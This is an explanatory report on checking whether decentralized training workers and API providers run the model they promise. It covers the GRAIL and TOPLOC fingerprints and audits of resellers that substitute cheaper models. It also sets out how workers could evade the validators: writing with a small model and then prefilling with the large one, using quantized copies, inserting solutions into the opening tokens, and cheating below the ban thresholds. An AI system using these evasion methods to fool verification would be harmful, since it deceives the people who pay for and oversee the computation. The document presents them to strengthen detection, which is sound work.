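The validators compare the GRAIL sketches and also require the worker's reported log probabilities to match the correct checkpoint's within a tolerance. If the tolerance is narrow enough, a worker that generates text with a quantized copy can't report that copy's probabilities without risking rejection. It has to run the promised model over the text and report that model's probabilities instead, so the importance ratio doesn't correct for the mismatch between the two models.

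Validators immediately ban a worker for about two hours if a sketch fails, because Templar Research found almost no false alarms in this check. At six minutes per window, the worker loses about 20 windows of pay. The validators also test whether the tokens have plausible probabilities. Honest rollouts sometimes fail this test, so validators ban a worker only if a significant fraction of its sampled rollouts fail in the same window. A worker that cheats on a small enough fraction of its rollouts can stay below this limit.

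| | INTELLECT-2 | grail-v0 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised model | 32 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Fingerprint | TOPLOC | GRAIL sketch |
| End of an answer | Maximum length, or an end token with a probability above 0.1 | Maximum length, or an end token with a plausible probability |
| Log probabilities | Trainer computes its own | Worker reports them and validators check them |
| Rewards | Validators check that they are within limits | Validators recompute them |
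| Use in training | After validation | During validation |
| Penalty | Loss of pay and removal | Ban of about two hours |

### Writing with a small model and proving with the large one

Activation fingerprints can't show how a worker chose its tokens, so a worker could write an answer with a small model and then run the promised model over the finished text. Both networks had to guard against this. Templar Research encountered the attack early in grail-v0's deployment. Prime Intellect acknowledged in June 2025 that the original version of TOPLOC could not detect when a worker had fed arbitrary text through the model.

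How much time the attack saves depends on how long the extra prefill pass takes. If prefill takes a quarter as long as generation and the small model needs a tenth of the large one's time, the worker finishes in 35% of the time an honest worker would need. In Prime Intellect's later SYNTHETIC-2 run, checking an answer took about one twenty-fifth as long as generating it. At that ratio, with the same small model, the worker would need 14% of the honest worker's time.

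The same trick is less profitable with an 8-bit copy of the promised model. Even with the 44% speedup that Qiu and colleagues measured, generation takes 69% of the original time. With a prefill pass added, the total is 94% if prefill takes a quarter of the original generation time, and 73% if it takes one twenty-fifth. The worker also needs enough memory for both the 8-bit copy and the full model. But GRAIL's standard software already uses a separate copy of the model for the sketches, so a worker can quantize only the copy that generates the text and keep the full speedup.

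Templar Research also found workers who altered only the first few tokens of an answer. A worker could, for example, begin with the solution to a mathematics problem and let the promised model continue. The model then doesn't have to work out the solution, so the answers are much shorter and the worker can produce more of them. The alteration is harder to detect from the answer as a whole because every token after the opening is a genuine sample from the promised model.

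This attack also exploits how grail-v0 selects its training data. The network produces three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer can use. The trainer discards groups in which every answer to a problem got the same reward, then prefers groups with high rewards per token and varied results. A worker who inserts the solution into only some of the answers could therefore produce the groups that rank highest. The model would then be trained on text it didn't write.

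### Two descriptions of the same evidence

Validators in both networks check the probability that the promised model assigns to each token in an answer to detect text from a smaller model. The two networks use different criteria for recognizing an honest answer.

Jaghouar and colleagues expect most tokens to have probabilities near 1, with fewer and fewer at lower values. If a small model wrote the text, they expect a second peak near zero, of tokens the large model would rarely choose. INTELLECT-2's validators treated these two peaks as a sign of cheating.

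According to Templar Research, token probabilities from large models normally form two peaks, one at reasonable probabilities and one near zero, while those from small models form a single peak near zero. Templar also says INTELLECT-2's developers noticed the same pattern, but the INTELLECT-2 report presents the second peak as evidence against the worker.

Both descriptions could be accurate for different models and tasks. If 50 words would fit equally well at some point in a text, even the correct model will give each a probability of only 2%. Such points are more common in stories than in algebra. A higher sampling temperature also produces more unlikely tokens. INTELLECT-2 was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and code, and Templar Research says it looked at "a handful" of open models. Neither source reports detection rates that would settle the question.

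A validator therefore can't apply the same rule about the number of peaks to every model. INTELLECT-2's rule would remove honest workers running a model that naturally has two peaks, while a validator that treats two peaks as normal would miss cheating when the promised model naturally has one. The validator has to set the threshold from honest rollouts by the promised model, on the same kind of problems and at the same temperature.

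grail-v0 avoids counting peaks. Templar Research tried several measures of the distribution's shape and found most of them too noisy. It settled on the 10th percentile, the value that the least likely tenth of an answer's tokens fall below, and in harder cases the median. Suppose an honest answer of 1,000 tokens has 60 with probabilities below 0.05. If a small model adds another 80 such tokens, the total is 140 and the 10th percentile falls below 0.05, while the median may hardly move. The validators calculate these figures for the whole answer and again for its opening, where a few inserted tokens have more effect.

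The threshold also has to change during training. As a model improves, its output distribution usually becomes more concentrated, which raises the probabilities of the tokens that honest workers sample. In INTELLECT-2's preliminary experiments, the distribution became less concentrated after about 150 steps, and training later collapsed. A threshold set for the first checkpoint could therefore miss cheating at one stage and flag honest workers at another.

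The trainer can recalibrate by generating some rollouts on its own machines with each new checkpoint. Alternatively, validators could compare each token's probability with the average expected under the promised model at that position, as *API-TAIL* does for commercial services. That comparison adjusts automatically when the model's predictions become more or less certain.

Even a well-calibrated distribution test will probably miss a quantized copy. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, 4-bit weights raised the average surprisal only slightly, and a harder problem can easily raise a single answer's surprisal by more than that. The seeded replay in the second version of TOPLOC should be much more sensitive.

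### SYNTHETIC-2's 37 penalties

SYNTHETIC-2 was the first large run to use that second version. Over three days in the summer of 2025, 1,253 GPUs generated four million answers to reasoning problems. The run produced a dataset for later training without updating a model, so old checkpoints were not an issue.

Some models were too large for one machine, so several workers each ran a few layers. If the final result passed, the validators accepted the whole group's work. If it failed, they replayed the computation stage by stage until they found the first worker whose output was wrong, and penalized only that worker.

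The validators imposed 37 penalties. Prime Intellect divides this by four million answers and reports a false-positive rate of 0.000925%, which suggests that honest workers were rarely penalized. The calculation assumes that all 37 penalties fell on honest workers, but Prime Intellect doesn't explain how it established this. If some of those workers had cheated, the true rate was even lower, though the rate per decision was higher if the validators judged whole files instead of single answers.

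Neither reading shows that the system caught cheating. A validator that accepted everything would have a false-positive rate of zero. Suppose 1% of the answers, or 40,000, came from quantized models. Even if all 37 penalties were deserved and each covered one answer, the validators would have caught fewer than one in 1,000 of those 40,000. The 37 penalties could have occurred even if nobody cheated.

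The trainer could measure the detection rate by having some of its own machines join the network under ordinary identities and submit rollouts from an 8-bit copy, an old checkpoint or a small model followed by prefill. If the validators caught all of 59 test rollouts of one kind, the trainer could be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of such rollouts. The validators shouldn't know which machines belong to the trainer, and the trainer should keep the test rollouts out of the training data. None of the published reports on INTELLECT-2, grail-v0 or SYNTHETIC-2 describes such a test.

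### After the first deployments

These reports describe each network around the time of its launch or first large run. They don't establish which checks each network uses at the end of 2026 or whether it still accepts strangers' machines. In July 2025, Prime Intellect was planning another distributed training run, with more tool-use tasks, as part of its work toward a model called INTELLECT-3.

Templar Research acknowledged that it had not ruled out attacks that use speculative decoding. For example, a worker could accept more of the draft model's proposals than it should. Templar Research planned to add stronger statistical tests of the log probabilities. It also wanted to allow some deliberate variation in how workers sample, which would make permitted behaviour harder to distinguish from forbidden behaviour.

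Tool use also makes rollouts harder to validate. In Miahi's run on Apple computers, the model searched a collection of research papers before answering, so each rollout contained search results that the model didn't write. A dishonest worker could insert the answer into those results, and the model's own tokens would still pass every test in this section. To prevent this, validators would have to repeat the searches or get the results from a source that the worker can't alter.

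## Interpreting an alarm, with findings from live services

A failed test shows that an endpoint's output differs from the reference by more than the auditor's threshold allows, but it doesn't show why. The cause can be a smaller model, quantization, an outdated chat template, a hidden system prompt, a sampling bug or an unusual GPU kernel. Only a smaller model or quantization saves the provider much money, and an honest provider may use an unusual kernel.

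Zhang and colleagues found that 80-query IRIS audits caught a different model 78% of the time, but also flagged the right model 61% of the time when only the reasoning effort had changed and 60% of the time when the endpoint used greedy sampling. An auditor can't tell from the alarm alone which of these differences caused it.

### Finding the cause

An auditor with the model's weights can separate the six causes with a few follow-up tests:

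| Cause | Difference at temperature zero | Difference without the provider's template | Test that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bug | Disappears | Remains | Compare answers at several temperatures |
| Outdated template | Remains | Disappears | Replay the answers under older templates |
| Hidden system prompt | Remains | Disappears | Look for extra input tokens on every request |
| Smaller model | Remains | Remains | Compare with likely substitutes |
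| Quantization | Remains | Remains | Compare with the auditor's own 8-bit and 4-bit copies |
| Different kernel | Remains | Remains | Compare with honest copies on other GPUs and engines |

Testing at temperature zero comes first because it removes the effect of a wrong temperature, cutoff or seed, unless the endpoint ignores the setting. A repetition penalty still affects which token ranks highest.

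To check whether the template caused the difference, the auditor needs an endpoint that continues raw text, which some providers of open-weight models offer. The auditor writes the promised template into the text by hand. If the difference disappears, the weights are probably fine and the provider's usual template or system prompt caused it. Most APIs report how many input tokens they processed, so a hidden prompt of 300 tokens should raise the count by about 300 on every request, unless the provider excludes it.

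Quantization and kernel differences are the hardest causes to tell apart. Some honest setups differ from the reference more than a quantized copy does, so the auditor may have to ask the provider which hardware and engine it uses.

With a closed model, the auditor can't replay anything but can change the settings on the developer's own API. If lowering the reasoning effort or adding a system prompt there reproduces the reseller's answers, the reseller may be running the right model with different settings.

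### Open-weight models

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies. They ran Model Equality Testing on ten sets of answers from each endpoint and flagged those that failed at least half of the tests. An endpoint serving the unmodified model would almost never fail that often by chance. They flagged 11 endpoints: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint at Azure, DeepInfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The team did not share its results with any provider before publication. This protected the audit's independence, but it also means the paper contains no explanations from the companies.

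Some of the differences were as large as those between different models. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from the reference weights on the test's distance scale. The same model was 0.03 from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.04 from Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Gao and colleagues report that some endpoints were further from the reference than a different model would have been.

Perplexity could have failed the test with the right weights if it ignored the requested temperature of 1 and used a lower one. That could also explain why Gao and colleagues saw less variation in its answers than in the reference model's. When they asked for the continuation of a book citation, for example, all three of the Perplexity answers they printed named the same publisher and year, while the reference answers varied. A comparison at temperature zero would have been a good next step.

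Zhang and colleagues compared providers with one another instead of with a reference model. They used OpenRouter to request random strings from 11 endpoints that together served three open-weight models. IRIS distinguished 14 of the 15 pairs of providers that advertised the same model. The table shows six of the pairs, with the AUC for distinguishing the two providers using a single answer.

| Model | Providers | Advertised precision | AUC |
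|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Novita and WandB | BF16 and FP16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepInfra and Together AI | FP8 and FP8 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Novita and Together AI | BF16 and FP8 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | DeepInfra and Novita | FP4 and FP8 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Nemo | DeepInfra and Novita | FP8 and FP8 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | DekaLLM and Novita | FP8 and FP8 | 1.00 |

The test had no tolerance band. It checked whether two endpoints differed at all, and with enough answers even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Counting every distinguishable pair as evidence of cheating would therefore put nearly every provider under suspicion. Requiring an AUC of at least 0.9 would leave six pairs, five of which involve DeepInfra's DeepSeek or DekaLLM's Mistral Nemo. DeepInfra advertised its endpoint as FP4. DekaLLM's advertised precision doesn't explain the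 difference, so an auditor should investigate that endpoint first. The 0.9 cutoff is only an illustration, and a real band would be set by comparing honest copies on different hardware.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to quantization and kernels, but their data can't establish this. They had no trusted reference, and a change of provider may alter much more than the precision, as they acknowledge about a similar comparison. In that comparison, IRIS perfectly separated a BF16 endpoint for Qwen3-235B from an FP8 one. The FP8 endpoint returned only one or two distinct strings in 100 requests, while the BF16 endpoint's answers varied. Rounding to 8 bits would not normally make a model repeat itself like that, so greedy sampling or a cache of earlier answers seems more likely.

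Karvonen and colleagues compared each of five Llama 3.1 8B services with copies of the model of known precision, which makes their audit easier to interpret. Replaying the answers from Cerebras and DeepInfra under those services' older template would show how much of the difference remains.

### Resellers of closed models

Substitution of an entirely different model is a more serious concern with resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 in regions where the developer doesn't offer it and don't document where they get that access. They found 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

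Between September and December 2025, the researchers audited eight models at each of three services, which they call A, E and H. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a set of prompts and finds the most similar model in its library. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.8%) matched a model other than the one advertised:

| Advertised model | Closest match | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A and E |
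| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A and E |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |

In a controlled test on three honest and three dishonest endpoints, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the 11 flagged endpoints probably differ from the official service.

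The names of the substitutes are less certain. A provider has no financial reason to replace GPT-5 mini with the more expensive GPT-5, so LLMmap may have confused two related models. Its identification of two GPT-5 endpoints as GLM-4-9B is also doubtful. GLM-4-9B has only 9 billion parameters, but the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, answered 3% of those problems correctly. LLMmap picks the closest model in its library, so the endpoints may have been running a model outside that library, or GPT-5 with altered settings.

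Difficult problems can help confirm a suspected match. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and GPT-4o mini 44.6%, too close to tell the models apart reliably. On AIME, GPT-4o mini scored 14.4%, more than four times Qwen's score.

An endpoint can also pass the identity check and still perform badly. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on a medical exam fell from 84% on the official API to about 37% on the services. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. The three services matched the official API's answers at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. This hints at a shared cause, such as relay software that drops a setting, but the data can't confirm it.

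The researchers don't extend their results to the 14 services they did not audit, and they treat a match as support for a model's identity, not proof of it. They use "deceptive model claim" to mean a mismatch between the advertised model and the evidence, without claiming that the operator intended to deceive. They did not contact the services, because doing so might have changed how the endpoints behaved. By the time they wrote the paper, four of the 17 services had shut down.

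Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict the loss of accuracy, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest relationship. Paying more did not protect customers of Service A, which charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten unnamed commercial gateways. They asked 55 questions five times each and used classifiers trained on the official APIs to identify the model behind each answer. The classifier recognized 97% of answers from the official GPT-5 API. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5. The classifier recognized at least 89% of the answers as GPT-5's at five of them, and between 13% and 71% at the other four.

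One gateway's score was 48%. It may have sent half its requests to another model, or it may have made a change to every request, such as a different system prompt, that confused the classifier on half the questions. Comparing the five repetitions of each question could help distinguish the two. With random mixing, answers to the same question would sometimes match GPT-5 and sometimes not, while a constant change would tend to affect the same questions every time.

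Lin and colleagues also tested whether models remembered facts over a 25-turn conversation. At the last two checkpoints, the official GPT-4o mini passed only one of five trials, then two of five. Without this baseline, an auditor could have blamed the gateways for forgetting. One gateway passed four of five trials at both checkpoints, better than the official API, which suggests that it was running something different. For GPT-4o, that gateway charged 63% more than its published prices implied. Another overcharged by 8%, and the other eight charged the expected amount.

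### Faults without substitution

The developer of a model can also serve it badly by accident. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs reduced the quality of Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality outputs too often. One bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, according to the status notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). In the worst hour, it affected 16% of that model's requests (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

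An outside auditor would have had trouble distinguishing this bug from mixing. It changed the answers to only some requests, and once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, that user's later requests tended to go there too, so the bad answers came in bursts. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic denies that it ever reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but bugs are a plausible explanation, since the company serves Claude on several kinds of hardware. A long-lasting problem is not evidence of intent, since Anthropic took weeks to find the faults.

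A fault may also lie outside the model. In April 2026, Anthropic traced another set of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the API was unaffected. An auditor who tested only the API would have found nothing wrong, even though the users' complaints were justified.

Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, tests other companies that serve it. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* says the company had seen large differences in how well vendors' versions called tools. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some vendors' tool-calling statistics were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference. A later round, in November 2025, tested whether vendors' versions of K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of the model, formatted tool calls correctly and called tools on the same prompts as the version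 on Moonshot's own API.

EvalScope, a testing tool that includes a version of this check, calculates the second measure as an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{a+b}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of prompts on which the official API and the vendor call a tool, and $c$ is the number on which both do. In one run, Moonshot's API called tools on 1,286 of 4,000 prompts, with no formatting errors. If a vendor also called tools on 1,286 prompts, but only 900 of them were prompts on which Moonshot's API did, its score would be 1,800 / 2,572, or 70%. A vendor that called tools at random at the same rate would score about 32%.

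A low score doesn't prove substitution. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who ran Kimi K2 himself on vLLM and at first got results very different from the official API's. He had no reason to cheat, so a vendor could fail the same way by running the software unmodified.

Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a newer version of Moonshot's tests that adds image questions, programming tasks and AIME problems, whose long answers reveal cache bugs and quantization that short benchmarks miss. Moonshot also works with the developers of vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers to fix faults in those inference engines. Vendors can test new models before release, and Moonshot plans to publish the vendors' results on a leaderboard.

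### Acting on an alarm

An auditor who sees an alarm should save the raw answers, timestamps and reported token counts before contacting the provider. The next steps are:

1. **Repeat the test with fresh prompts.** Suppose 10 of 100 providers substitute, and a test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. It will flag eight dishonest providers and four or five honest ones, so only 64% of its alarms are correct. If it flags a provider again on new prompts, the probability of substitution rises to 97%, as long as the errors in the two tests are independent.

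2. **Test a known-honest endpoint at the same time.** This can be the developer's API or a copy that the auditor runs, preferably on more than one kind of GPU. If it fails too, the problem is probably in the test. For example, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest flagging an endpoint if the standard deviation of its response time exceeds 15% of the average. In the measurements by Lin and colleagues, the official GPT-4o API varied by 35% to 67%, so this rule would flag the developer's own service.

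3. **Ask the provider for its configuration.** The request should cover every item in the specification, along with any recent changes. A useful answer makes a prediction that the auditor can test. If the provider blames an old template, replaying the answers under that template should remove most of the difference. The auditor should keep some prompts secret so that the provider can't fix only those.

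4. **Estimate the size of the effect.** A p-value doesn't show how much the customer lost. The auditor should estimate the share of requests affected and compare accuracy on the customer's own tasks. Statistical distance is a poor substitute for this. In a programming test by Gao and colleagues, it explained only 39% of the variation in how much providers' accuracy differed.

5. **Choose a remedy.** If the provider finds an honest fault with little effect, it should correct the fault and the auditor should retest. If customers paid for something they did not get, they have a case for a refund whatever the cause. Suppose 30% of the answers came from a model that sells for a quarter of the price. The overcharge is then 30% × 75%, or 22.5% of the bill. If the auditor can only be confident that the share was at least 20%, the refund it can support is 15%. Exclusion makes sense if the difference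 remains after a promised correction, if the tests contradict the stated configuration, or if the provider treats recognized audits differently from other traffic.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend a stricter rule for research: avoid an endpoint as soon as it fails any stage of their checks. This is reasonable for a researcher using an anonymous reseller, who has no contract to enforce and may publish results under the wrong model's name. A customer with a contract can investigate first. Without a tolerance band, the strict rule could exclude almost every provider.
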